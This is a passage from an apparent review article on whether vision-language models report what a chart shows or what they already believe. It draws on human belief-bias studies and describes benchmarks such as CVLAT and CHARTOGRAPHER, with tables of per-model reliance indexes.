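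The odds of finding the gorilla were almost five times higher for students without hypotheses. With only 33 students, the effect size is very uncertain, although a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher took the idea from a famous film in which about half of viewers fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit because they are busy counting basketball passes. Those viewers had the gorilla in front of them, whereas students with hypotheses very often didn't plot the data, since they could answer the questions without a plot. They were more like an analyst who runs the requested test and stops than a model that describes a rising line as falling.

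In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) accept that a bad hypothesis is a liability but disagree with Yanai and Lercher's case for exploring data without any hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher's experiment supports a narrower conclusion than their paper's title. Its hypotheses directed students' attention to averages and correlations, and a hypothesis about the shape of the data would presumably have led them to plot the data right away.

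### When a conclusion sounds right

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument or data by whether the conclusion is believable. Arguments test this tendency more cleanly than graphs do, because logic determines the right answer and nobody has to estimate anything by eye. The standard experiments, in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

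One of their valid arguments is roughly that no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping the two groups in the premises leaves the conclusion just as believable but makes the argument invalid. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are, every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette. Evans and colleagues also reversed the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which gave them a valid and an invalid argument with a conclusion few people would believe.

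Students at Plymouth Polytechnic had to assume that the premises were true and say whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage who accepted each type of argument. A perfect reasoner would score 100 in the first two columns and 0 in the last two.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
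| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| All, weighted by students | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. In the first experiment, they were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. Evans and colleagues thought some students might have misunderstood the task, so the instructions in the third experiment stressed twice that the answer should be yes if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but the bias remained large.

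Many students also thought aloud. Some talked only about the conclusion, and 73% of their answers on invalid but believable arguments followed belief. Others started from the premises and worked towards the conclusion, as the instructions required, and 54% of their answers followed belief. The bias was therefore weaker in students who visibly reasoned as instructed, but it didn't disappear. The students also didn't divide neatly into logical and biased groups. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid but unbelievable arguments. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second. The same person could accept one argument and reject the other, much as one model gave three different accounts of the tree plot in bluffbench.

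### Does belief damage the reasoning itself?

The bottom row of the table shows that students accepted valid arguments 46 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable. When the conclusion was believable, the gap was only 18 points. Most theorists took this to mean that people reason better when they dislike a conclusion, perhaps because they examine the argument more closely.

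Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that the difference could be an artefact (recounted in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018). Suppose that arguments vary in how strong they seem, and that a person accepts every argument above a certain bar. If a believable conclusion makes the person more willing to accept an argument, the bar drops and most arguments clear it, whether they are valid or not. The gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments then shrinks, even though the person's ability to tell them apart may not have changed.

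Klauer and Kellen objected in 2011, and Dube's group replied in 2012. Kellen and Dube later joined Trippas in the 2018 analysis, which pooled 22 studies in which 993 people rated their confidence in each judgment. Believability did not generally change how well people told valid from invalid arguments. The analysis gave only a 68% probability that people did better with unbelievable conclusions. But people differed, and the differences seem to be related to reasoning ability. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes earlier work in which belief affected people's accuracy as well as their willingness to call an argument valid, but only under certain conditions, such as higher cognitive ability, complex arguments and unlimited time.

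In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) showed people two syllogisms side by side and asked which one was valid. People had to choose exactly one, so that a general readiness to say yes would not favor either. The researchers found no belief bias when both arguments were in view. When people could view only one set of premises at a time, they were more accurate with unbelievable conclusions, as the older theories had predicted. This suggests that the effect of belief depends on how easily people can compare the evidence.

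The simplest version of each position looks wrong, because belief does not always damage reasoning but sometimes does more than make people say yes. Trippas and colleagues add that even the tendency to say yes is hard to interpret. They can't use their statistical model to determine whether a believable conclusion lowers people's standard for accepting an argument or makes every argument feel stronger. Xiong and colleagues face a similar problem with scatterplots. Someone who believes two variables are related and reports a correlation of 0.6 may have seen a stronger correlation or only chosen a higher number.

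In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue that theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic don't need to oppose logic and belief. People who think they are being asked how likely a conclusion is, given everything they know, have good reason to favour a believable one. But Evans and colleagues had asked a different question, so people who answered the probabilistic one were still not following the instructions.

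### Language models show a similar bias without pictures

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models three kinds of reasoning problem in text. On the easiest, judging whether one statement follows from another, both were fairly reliable and the content mattered little. On syllogisms, both were biased towards believable conclusions. On the Wason selection task, which involves deciding which cards to turn over to check a rule, both did better when the rule was realistic than when it was abstract or arbitrary.

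These problems contained no image, so a weak image encoder can't explain why the models favoured believable answers. That makes it more likely that part of the mtcars error arises in the language model, however well the image is encoded. But these models dated from 2022 and were several generations older than the ones Couch and Altman tested. For recent agents, the closest evidence is Zhang and Li's 2026 experiment, in which agents followed reversed data much more often when codes replaced the gene names. Xiong's scatterplots similarly compared real names with "X" and "Y", and the effect was in the same direction. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because one experiment counted answers and the other measured shifts along a scale.

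People and models may make similar errors for different reasons. Lee and colleagues, who tested how models read charts that contradict well-known facts, cite research on human bias only as motivation, without assuming a shared mechanism. Models may have picked up the human habit of accepting whatever sounds true, since they learn from text that people wrote. Or training to predict text may itself favour believable sentences because they are more common. Neither explanation involves the kind of confusion a student felt on seeing a red spade.

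### Why did thirty people follow the chart?

The human results seem to conflict with one from 2026. Lee and colleagues gave their test to 30 people, and every person's answers matched the chart more often than they matched the facts, though about 13% of all answers matched the facts and not the chart.

Part of the conflict comes from how each experiment measures the bias. Xiong's participants judged correlations on a slider, which can show a bias of 0.1. Lee's participants chose between separate answers, such as China or South Korea for the larger population, and a bias that small would rarely change which of two clearly different bars looks taller. The same person could therefore show the bias in Xiong's experiment and choose the right bar in Lee's.

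The setting also encouraged people to rely on the chart. Participants knew that the questions were about interpreting visualisations, and all 48 questions used charts that contradicted the facts. In Bruner and Postman's experiment, people recognised a trick card far more easily once they had seen two or three others, so Lee's participants may well have stopped expecting the usual facts after a few of these charts. We also don't know how strong their expectations were to begin with, because the researchers tested what models already believed by asking the same questions without a chart, but didn't do this with people. A participant who didn't know which of two countries has more inhabitants could only rely on the chart.

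The quality of the evidence probably matters too. Readers can answer many of Lee's questions by looking up a value or finding the larger of two quantities. Xiong and colleagues left the numbers off the axes so that nobody could calculate the correlation, and a correlation of 0.4 is hard to judge from a cloud of dots anyway. They also cite earlier findings that people are more biased when data are more uncertain. The playing card results fit this pattern, since longer exposures led to fewer errors. For graphs, though, the evidence comes mainly from comparing different experiments. A direct test would keep the labels the same and vary the scatter, or show the same plot with and without numbers on its axes.

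If the idea is right, the reversed mtcars plot is an easy case, because the direction of its slope is clear and readers can look at it for as long as they like. The models of late 2025 therefore failed on a kind of evidence that people seem to follow quite reliably. Many human analysts might do no better than the models at noticing the subtle flaws in bluffbench2, which are closer to Xiong's scatterplots and the students' gorilla.

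## How can a reported prior be told apart from a misread chart?

A model can describe a chart wrongly because it misread the chart or because it reported a prior, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Accuracy can overstate how well a model reads truthful charts, since the model also gets credit for facts it already knew. On an altered chart, the model may read correctly but still report what it knows, in which case accuracy understates how well it reads.

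Both problems affect two established tests. The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), written for people, has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 kinds of chart, and its data mostly match the real world. A variant called reVLAT keeps the kinds of chart and question but randomises the values. When Lee and colleagues gave both tests to 15 models, GPT-5.5 scored 80% on VLAT and 66% on reVLAT. Memory may account for 14 points of the VLAT score. Or GPT-5.5 may have read some of the random charts correctly and answered with the real-world facts anyway, in which case the reVLAT score understates how well it reads charts. Lee and colleagues think this ambiguity helps explain why two earlier studies disagreed about whether GPT-4V relied on prior knowledge to answer questions about charts.

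Benchmark scores can greatly overstate how well a model reads images. In *MMGist* (2026), models given questions from popular benchmarks without the pictures still answered 67% correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

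### A grid with four cells

Lee and colleagues judge separately whether an answer matches the chart and whether it matches the facts, instead of making a single judgment of right or wrong.

| | Matches the facts | Contradicts the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the chart | Source ambiguity | Visual override |
| Contradicts the chart | Factual override | Model failure |

In one example, a model is shown a bar chart of the populations of China and South Korea and asked which is larger. If the chart is truthful, "China" counts as source ambiguity, because the answer could come from the bars or from memory, and any other answer is a model failure. If the chart shows South Korea as larger, "South Korea" is a visual override and "China" is a factual override.

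A model that couldn't read the bars and chose between the two countries at random would give answers labeled "factual override" half the time, so the label alone doesn't show that the model reported its prior.

Random data don't solve this, because a random chart may not contradict any fact that a model could report instead. For example, no such fact exists for reVLAT's scatterplots of arbitrary heights and weights. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote the Counterfactual Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (CVLAT), the 48 questions they also gave to 30 people. Its charts contradict widely known facts about topics such as economies and natural phenomena. Each question offers the chart's answer, the factual answer and "Omit", and some also offer one or two wrong answers that match neither the chart nor the facts.

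### The anonymised chart and the question-only control

Two controls help separate the explanations. The anonymised chart replaces the names in the altered chart with neutral placeholders, so no fact about China applies. A model that still answers wrongly has trouble reading the chart. The question-only control is the original question without a chart, which shows whether the model has the prior. If a model reads the anonymised bars correctly, answers "China" without a chart, and answers "China" again when the chart shows South Korea as larger, then misreading is an unlikely explanation for the error.

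The question-only control is easy to skip because test designers tend to assume that a model expects what they expect. Vankadaru and DuTell kept only pictures that contradicted the answer a model gave without the image. In one of their tests, they dropped between 75 and 109 of the 500 pictures, depending on the model. A wrong answer on those pictures would have been weak evidence about the model's priors.

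Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, used a similar design for software diagrams, in which an arrow from Dog to Animal means that a dog is a kind of animal. One version of each diagram has the arrow the usual way round, another reverses it, and a third replaces the names with their initials. The gap between the usual and reversed versions persisted when they enlarged the diagrams to as much as twice the size, so small images are an unlikely cause. The enlargement test is weaker evidence of a prior than the version with initials, because a model that confuses the two ends of an arrow may do no better with a bigger arrow.

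A control diagram needs to be as complicated as the diagram it is compared with, or the comparison can mislead. When the diagrams were made harder by adding a third class and another reversed arrow, average accuracy fell from 46% to 34%. It fell just as much when the third class came with an arrow that agreed with expectations. Most of the extra errors therefore seem to come from having more to read rather than from a stronger conflict.

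The wording of the question-only control also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that models did worse on benchmark questions when they were told the picture was missing and asked to guess than when they were asked about the picture as if it were there. Lee and colleagues' prompt is closer to the first kind, because it tells the model to use its knowledge of the world and to choose "Omit" if it doesn't know. Their control may therefore underestimate how strong the prior is when a chart is present.

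Even good controls can't always trace an error to one cause, because an unclear picture and a strong prior can produce it together. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred their pictures to different degrees and measured how strongly each model preferred the expected answer without a picture. Both clarity and the strength of the prior affected the result in nearly every model, and the two effects added up on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds that the model follows the picture). As an invented example, suppose a model follows the picture 88% of the time against a weak prior and 62% against a strong one. A blur that lowers the log-odds by 1.5 would reduce these figures to 62% and 27%. With the strong prior, the model now usually gives the expected answer, but it would usually follow the picture if either the picture were sharper or the prior were weaker.

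Clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides a particular case is still unknown. Testers have to blur pictures at the size the model uses, because three of the models shrink every picture first. Shrinking removed most of the blur from full-size pictures, which made clarity look irrelevant.

*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) asks models two questions about each of 3,049 altered pictures, one for the answer in the picture and one for the answer from prior knowledge, and scores the two together. A model that gets both right very probably read the picture and knew the fact. This is a cleaner test of ability, but it doesn't show which answer the model would choose when the question doesn't specify which one to give, as in the mtcars test.

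### Turning the answers into an index

Lee and colleagues combine the altered chart and the two controls into one number. First they correct for guessing. For each question, *S* is the share of trials in which the model chose the answer of interest, *W* is the share in which it chose any of the remaining options, and *D* is the number of those remaining options:

$$\text{corrected score} = \max\left(0,\ S - \frac{W}{D}\right)$$

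A model that guesses will spread its choices evenly, so it scores about zero. On the altered chart, both the chart's answer and the factual answer are of interest, so a four-option question has *D* = 2. In the controls, only one answer is of interest, so *D* = 3.

The visual fidelity score (VF) compares how often the model gives the chart's answer on the altered chart with how well it reads the anonymised one. The factual alignment score (FA) compares how often it gives the factual answer on the altered chart with how often it does so without a chart. The reliance index combines them:

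$$\text{VF} = \frac{\text{chart's answer, altered chart}}{\text{right answer, anonymised chart}} \qquad \text{FA} = \frac{\text{factual answer, altered chart}}{\text{factual answer, question only}}$$

$$\text{reliance index} = \frac{\text{VF} - \text{FA}}{\text{VF} + \text{FA}}$$

All four quantities in the first line are corrected scores. Lee and colleagues add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The index runs from −1, for a model that gives only the factual answer, to +1, for one that gives only the chart's answer. A model's overall index is the average over all questions.

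Suppose a model answers a four-option question about one altered chart. It picks the chart's answer on 30% of trials, the factual answer on 60%, and one of the other two options on the remaining 10%. It is right on 85% of the anonymised trials and 70% of the question-only trials.

| Quantity | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Chart's answer, altered chart | 0.30 − 0.10/2 | 0.25 |
| Factual answer, altered chart | 0.60 − 0.10/2 | 0.55 |
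| Right answer, anonymised chart | 0.85 − 0.15/3 | 0.80 |
| Factual answer, question only | 0.70 − 0.30/3 | 0.60 |

VF is 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31, and FA is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92, which gives an index of about −0.49. Because the model read the anonymised chart well, its preference for the factual answer is hard to explain as a misreading. The result depends only modestly on the wording of the question-only control. If a less cautious prompt had raised the 70% to 80%, the index would have been about −0.41.

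The division can make the index misleading for models that barely read charts. Suppose another model is right on 28% of the anonymised trials, where guessing would give 25%, so its corrected score is only 0.04. On the altered chart, it picks the chart's answer on 20% of trials, the factual answer on 60% and another answer on the remaining 20%. VF is then 0.10/0.04, or 2.5. If it does as well without a chart as the first model did, FA is about 0.83 and the index is +0.5. That value indicates that the model strongly favours the chart, even though it gave the factual answer three times as often as the chart's answer.

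xAI's Grok 4.3 is a real case of an inflated score. It chose the chart's answer on only 17% of trials, but its average VF is 1.07. Lee and colleagues note that VF and FA can exceed 1 for weak readers and treat the index as the summary because it can't leave the range from −1 to +1. That keeps the number within bounds but doesn't make it reliable.

An index near zero can mean that a model gives the two answers equally often on every question, that it follows the chart on half of the questions and the facts on the other half, or that many of its answers match neither. The index can also be positive when VF is lower than FA, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 (VF 0.55, FA 0.67, index +0.12), because an average of ratios need not agree with a ratio of averages. The index is therefore best read next to the plain percentages for each type of answer.

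### Changing the data behind a published chart

CVLAT covers only charts about well-known facts. *CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) starts from published charts of many kinds and changes their data. A language model reconstructs each chart's data and writes code to redraw it, then compares its version with the original and makes up to five revisions. People check the difficult cases. For each chart, the model writes one program that generates ten new datasets with the same structure and another that computes the right answer from the data, so nobody has to read the new charts to label them. The question normally stays the same. The final set has 440 questions about 321 charts.

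Redrawing a chart could make it easier or harder to read, so Jiang and colleagues also ask each question about a redrawn version that uses the original data. On a set of scientific figures, models did somewhat better with the redrawn versions, perhaps because the published images were less sharp.

If a model answered correctly on the original chart, its answers on the new versions fall into three groups. Suppose the line peaks in May on the original chart and in August on the new version, and the model correctly answered "May" for the original. For the new version, "August" is a correct update. "May" is a stale prediction, because it is wrong and repeats the earlier answer. "June" is a noisy update, because the model changed its answer but got it wrong. On ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three sources of charts, commercial models gave stale predictions for 9% of the new versions and noisy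 updates for 33%.

Jiang and colleagues warn that the groups describe behaviour and not its cause, so stale predictions can't simply be counted as reported priors, or noisy updates as misreadings. A model may repeat the original answer, "May", because it remembers the published chart or because it missed the change in the line. A wrong answer can also be stale by chance. If a question has only two possible answers and the right one has changed, every wrong answer is stale. A noisy update can come from a prior too, for example if the model names the month in which similar data usually peak. And some of the new datasets leave the right answer unchanged, so a model that always repeated itself would still be counted as making some correct updates.

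Jiang and colleagues also compared the explanations that models gave for the original and new charts. A language-model judge rated GPT-5.4's reuse of specific claims at 89 out of 100 when the answer was stale and 59 when it was noisy. This is consistent with the model recalling the original chart, but explanations that reach the same answer tend to share claims anyway.

The reconstructed charts provide a baseline because they show the same data as the originals. On ChartMuseum, the 15 models together failed on 22% of the reconstructions whose originals they had answered correctly. On new versions of such charts, they failed about half the time. So a large part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from models that give different answers to different drawings of the same data, or that were lucky the first time.

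### Sensitivity and criterion

Sorting wrong answers doesn't help when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a plot rises or falls. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, suits this case better. It assumes that each plot gives the model some evidence for "positive" (rising) and that the model says "positive" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence from rising plots and from falling plots, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. When *c* is above zero, the model is biased against saying "positive".

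The distinction matters because models with nearly the same accuracy can need opposite corrections. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two models on deciding whether to use a tool. They scored 65% and 64%, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have.

Two rates are enough to calculate both quantities. *H* is the share of rising plots that the model calls positive, and *F* is the share of falling plots that it wrongly calls positive:

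$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.95) is 1.64 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64.

Suppose a model describes 200 rising and 200 falling plots, first with neutral labels and then with labels that suggest a fall, such as horsepower and fuel economy. The first two rows of the table give hypothetical results. The other two show what would have happened if only the criterion or only the sensitivity had changed.

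| Case | Rising plots called positive | Falling plots called positive | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Labels that suggest a fall | 40% | 0.5% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Only the criterion changes | 59% | 0.1% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Only the sensitivity changes | 88% | 12% | 2.3 | 0 |

Overall accuracy drops from 95% to about 70%. The model becomes much more reluctant to say "positive", as one would expect from a prior. But that reluctance alone would have left it correct on about 59% of the rising plots, and it was correct on only 40%, so its answers have also become less informative about the plots. Researchers studying belief bias in people argued over the distinction between these two effects.

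Sensitivity can fall even if the labels don't make the plots harder to read. Suppose the model ignores the plot and says "negative" on 58% of trials, but reads as well as before on the rest. It would call 40% of rising plots and 2% of falling ones positive, for a sensitivity of 1.8.

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for rising and falling plots. If it doesn't, a change in the threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on trivia questions and found unequal variation in all of them. In the invented case, a change in the threshold could explain the whole result only if the evidence varied about twice as much for falling plots as for rising ones. But when *Represented but misread* (2026) deliberately changed the response bias of language models judging texts, mainly the threshold moved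 and sensitivity stayed about the same, as the theory requires.

A preference for a particular word can also look like a prior. Dong and colleagues repeated their questions reversed, so that "no" meant the model should act. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no". A chart test could guard against this by asking "Does the plot rise?" in half of the trials and "Does the plot fall?" in the other half.

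Signal detection also needs many plots. If the model never calls a falling plot positive, *F* is zero and *z*(*F*) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asked models whether two photos showed the same animal, used a standard fix that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this fix, sensitivity would be 2.6 if the model made no mistakes on the 200 falling plots, 2.2 if it made one and 1.9 if it made three. The 11 famous-data plots in bluffbench are far too few for this analysis.

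### Graders, answer options and leaked tests

Users usually want a description of a chart, and a person or a program has to grade it. Cacioli's automatic scorer compared short answers to trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. When people checked 1,200 of its decisions, they found that it had rejected 30% of the correct answers, mostly because they were too long or used wording that wasn't on the list. Language models are more flexible graders, but they can give credit wrongly. The one Altman and Couch used gave credit for a correct sentence that the researchers had inserted themselves. Jiang and colleagues tried three different language models as judges on ChartMuseum, and any two agreed on about 98% of decisions. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but all three could make the same mistakes, and no people checked their decisions.

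Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade, but models may favour an option because of its position. Lee and colleagues therefore asked each question 120 times, once for every order of the five options. This produced 5,760 trials per model but only 48 different questions, so the results remain uncertain. For six of the 15 models, the 95% interval for the reliance index includes zero, so the direction of their preference is unclear. Listing the options may also make the task easier. A choice between China and South Korea shows the model that South Korea is a possible answer, while nobody suggested to the models in the mtcars test that the slope might be positive.

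Few tests vary the size of the conflict. Lee and colleagues leave this to future work, so their results can't show how small a discrepancy has to be before a model stops reporting it. A larger change is easier to see but less plausible, and it isn't obvious which effect will be stronger. The strength of the prior also varies. In the software diagrams, reversing the arrow lowered open models' accuracy by about 51 percentage points for inheritance, where the names strongly suggest a direction, but by only 8 for a vaguer relation called dependency. Part of that difference arose because the models already did badly on ordinary dependency diagrams, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

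Finally, a public test can end up in the training data of the models it tests. Posit suspects this has happened with bluffbench. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a benchmark's name in the prompt significantly raised accuracy, which suggests that models had learned its patterns. Jiang and colleagues' method offers some protection against memorised answers, because the same code can produce new charts with new answers.

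## Which models follow the chart, and which follow what they know?

In early 2024, two research groups tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and disagreed about whether it used the charts. *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy* (Bendeck and Stasko, 2024) tested it on the VLAT with the original, truthful data. GPT-4V scored 19.7 points, while people average 28.8. According to Lee and colleagues, Bendeck and Stasko thought it unlikely that GPT-4V was answering from prior knowledge. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (Hong, Seto and colleagues, 2025) used the randomised data of reVLAT and concluded that GPT-4V and Google's Gemini relied heavily on prior knowledge.

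For GPT-4V, the second group was probably closer to the truth. Twelve questions in each test ask about the highest or lowest value, such as which Asian country has the fastest internet. GPT-4V got 8 of the 12 right on the truthful charts. On the randomised charts it averaged about 22%, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and in 120 trials it never named the country the chart showed as fastest. Hong and colleagues had made every right answer different from the one in the VLAT, so a model that repeated the old answer would always be wrong. But GPT-4V was right 85% of the time when asked about the tallest man in a scatterplot of arbitrary heights, where it had no fact to recall.

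GPT-4V's weak spot on the truthful charts was reading exact values, where it got only 3 of 13 questions right. This also fits the explanation, because general knowledge is often enough to identify the country with the fastest internet, but rarely enough to give the exact speed.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because Hong and colleagues made the model answer with a single letter and guess if unsure, while Bendeck and Stasko let it skip questions. A model can also score near zero for reasons unrelated to its priors. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with reVLAT, repeated the experiment with new charts and newer models. GPT-5.2 Pro was right 91% of the time, and on 41 of the 53 questions it was right every time. Yet it always failed to find the maximum in a stacked area chart, a task that 97% of people managed in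 the original VLAT. The layers in such a chart are stacked, so a reader who follows a layer's upper edge instead of its thickness may give the same wrong answer every time.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 94% on the same test and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%. Claude's score is probably too low, because it tended to explain its reasoning instead of giving only a letter, and the scoring program marked some of its right answers wrong. Current models read charts far better than GPT-4V did, so we can infer little about them from the dispute over GPT-4V.

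### From truthful to randomised charts

Lee and colleagues gave both tests to 15 models, the newest from April 2026. They ran each test with two prompts, one that asked only for a letter and one that made the model describe what it looked at, list the values it read and explain its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models. People averaged 65.5% on the truthful charts.

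| Model | Truthful, letter only | Randomised, letter only | Truthful, explained | Randomised, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 66.2 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.4 | 63.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.2 | 38.8 | 67.4 | 65.1 |
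| Grok 4.20 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 75.0 | 70.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 6.4 points, equivalent to between three and four questions out of 53. Its scores on the randomised questions have a standard deviation of 24 points, about what we would expect if it failed three or four questions nearly every time and answered the rest correctly. Reliance on a prior could produce that pattern, but so could a few questions that are hard for some other reason, like the one with the stacked area chart, and just as easily.

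GPT-5.5's score fell further, by 14 points, but the drop shrank to 6 points when the model explained its answers. Explaining also raised its score on the randomised charts by 22 points. Much of its trouble with random data therefore came from having to answer immediately. The open models showed the same pattern on average, falling from 59% to 52% when they answered with only a letter and from 75% to 73% when they explained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, because explaining lowered its score on both tests.

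This matters for the study's other results because Lee and colleagues ran each model that has adjustable reasoning at its lowest reasoning setting, to make the results easier to reproduce. Reasoning was off for the Claude and Grok models and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at a setting called "low", so it may have reasoned a little before answering, which could partly explain its lead over Claude Opus 4.7.

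### When the chart contradicts a known fact

The conflict test, CVLAT, was run with just the letter-only prompt. The table shows the results for its 48 questions, starting with the models that lean most towards the chart. The second and third columns are the two controls. The reliance index runs from −1 (facts only) to +1 (chart only).

| Model | Reads the anonymised chart (%) | Knows the fact (%) | Chart's answer (%) | Factual answer (%) | Reliance index | 95% interval |
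|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 89 | 91 | 6 | +0.89 | +0.77 to +0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92 | 83 | 79 | 14 | +0.67 | +0.44 to +0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75 | 81 | 50 | 37 | +0.33 | +0.04 to +0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 85 | 64 | 31 | +0.31 | +0.05 to +0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 85 | 49 | 38 | +0.25 | −0.01 to +0.50 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82 | 78 | 56 | 31 | +0.21 | −0.07 to +0.47 |
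| Gemma 4 31B | 71 | 74 | 46 | 38 | +0.17 | −0.11 to +0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 75 | 49 | 43 | +0.12 | −0.15 to +0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46 | 63 | 33 | 47 | +0.05 | −0.27 to +0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 85 | 33 | 54 | −0.11 | −0.37 to +0.15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 34 | 64 | 17 | 60 | −0.29 | −0.48 to −0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | 77 | 25 | 55 | −0.34 | −0.52 to −0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60 | 63 | 28 | 54 | −0.36 | −0.61 to −0.10 |
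| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 63 | 38 | 51 | −0.50 | −0.72 to −0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36 | 58 | 17 | 58 | −0.59 | −0.78 to −0.37 |

Lee and colleagues say that most of the models favour the chart, because nine of the 15 have a positive index. But only four of those nine are clearly above zero. Five models clearly favour the facts. For the other six (GPT-5.5, both Gemma models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 4 Maverick), the interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show which way they lean. GPT-5.5 falls just short of clearly favouring the chart.

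Release date explains little of this. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 both came out in late April 2026, but their indexes have opposite signs. The company is a better predictor, since every Google and Anthropic model has a positive index and every Meta and xAI model a negative one. Companies differ in their training data, image encoders and later fine-tuning, and those with closed models don't disclose most of the details, so the results can't show which of these differences matters.

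Models that read charts accurately also tend to answer from them. Across the 15 models, the correlation between reading the anonymised charts correctly and the reliance index is about 0.75, even though the index already adjusts for reading ability. A plausible reason is that a model that reads the bars clearly has stronger evidence against the fact it knows. Knowing more facts doesn't seem to make a model favour them over the chart, since Gemini 3.1 Pro knows the most facts and gives the factual answer least often.

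Reading ability doesn't fully explain which models follow the chart. Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-5.5 read the anonymised charts about equally well, and GPT-5.5 has learned far more of the facts. Yet Qwen3-VL-32B gave the factual answer more often than the chart's, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Qwen3-VL-32B is therefore the study's best example of a model following its prior over a chart it could usually read. The Grok models are poorer examples, despite Grok 4.20's lower index, because they misread about two thirds of the anonymised charts and may have given the factual answer only when they couldn't read the bars.

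The drop in a model's score from truthful to randomised charts is a poor predictor of what the model does when a chart conflicts with what it knows, and its correlation with the reliance index is only about −0.08. In CVLAT, Grok 4.20 gave the factual answer more than three times as often as the chart's, even though its scores on the earlier tests had barely fallen when the data were randomised. Those scores had little room to fall because they were already close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

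### Thirty people on the same questions

The 30 people who took CVLAT were American adults from an online research panel. They gave the chart's answer to 61% of the questions and the factual answer to 13%. The remaining 26% were other wrong answers, skipped questions and timeouts. Every participant had a positive reliance index, from +0.12 to +0.94, with an average of +0.64. After the usual correction for guessing, their accuracy was 54%, close to the 52% people scored on the original VLAT. So the altered charts were not noticeably harder to read than ordinary ones.

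Three models gave the chart's answer more often than people did, but they made different kinds of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the chart's answer 64% of the time, slightly more often than people, and factual answers made up most of its errors but fewer than half of people's. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the factual answer about as often as people did and made far fewer other mistakes. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the factual answer less often than people.

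The index for people isn't strictly comparable with the models' because the participants didn't take the two controls.

### Does a larger model trust its knowledge more?

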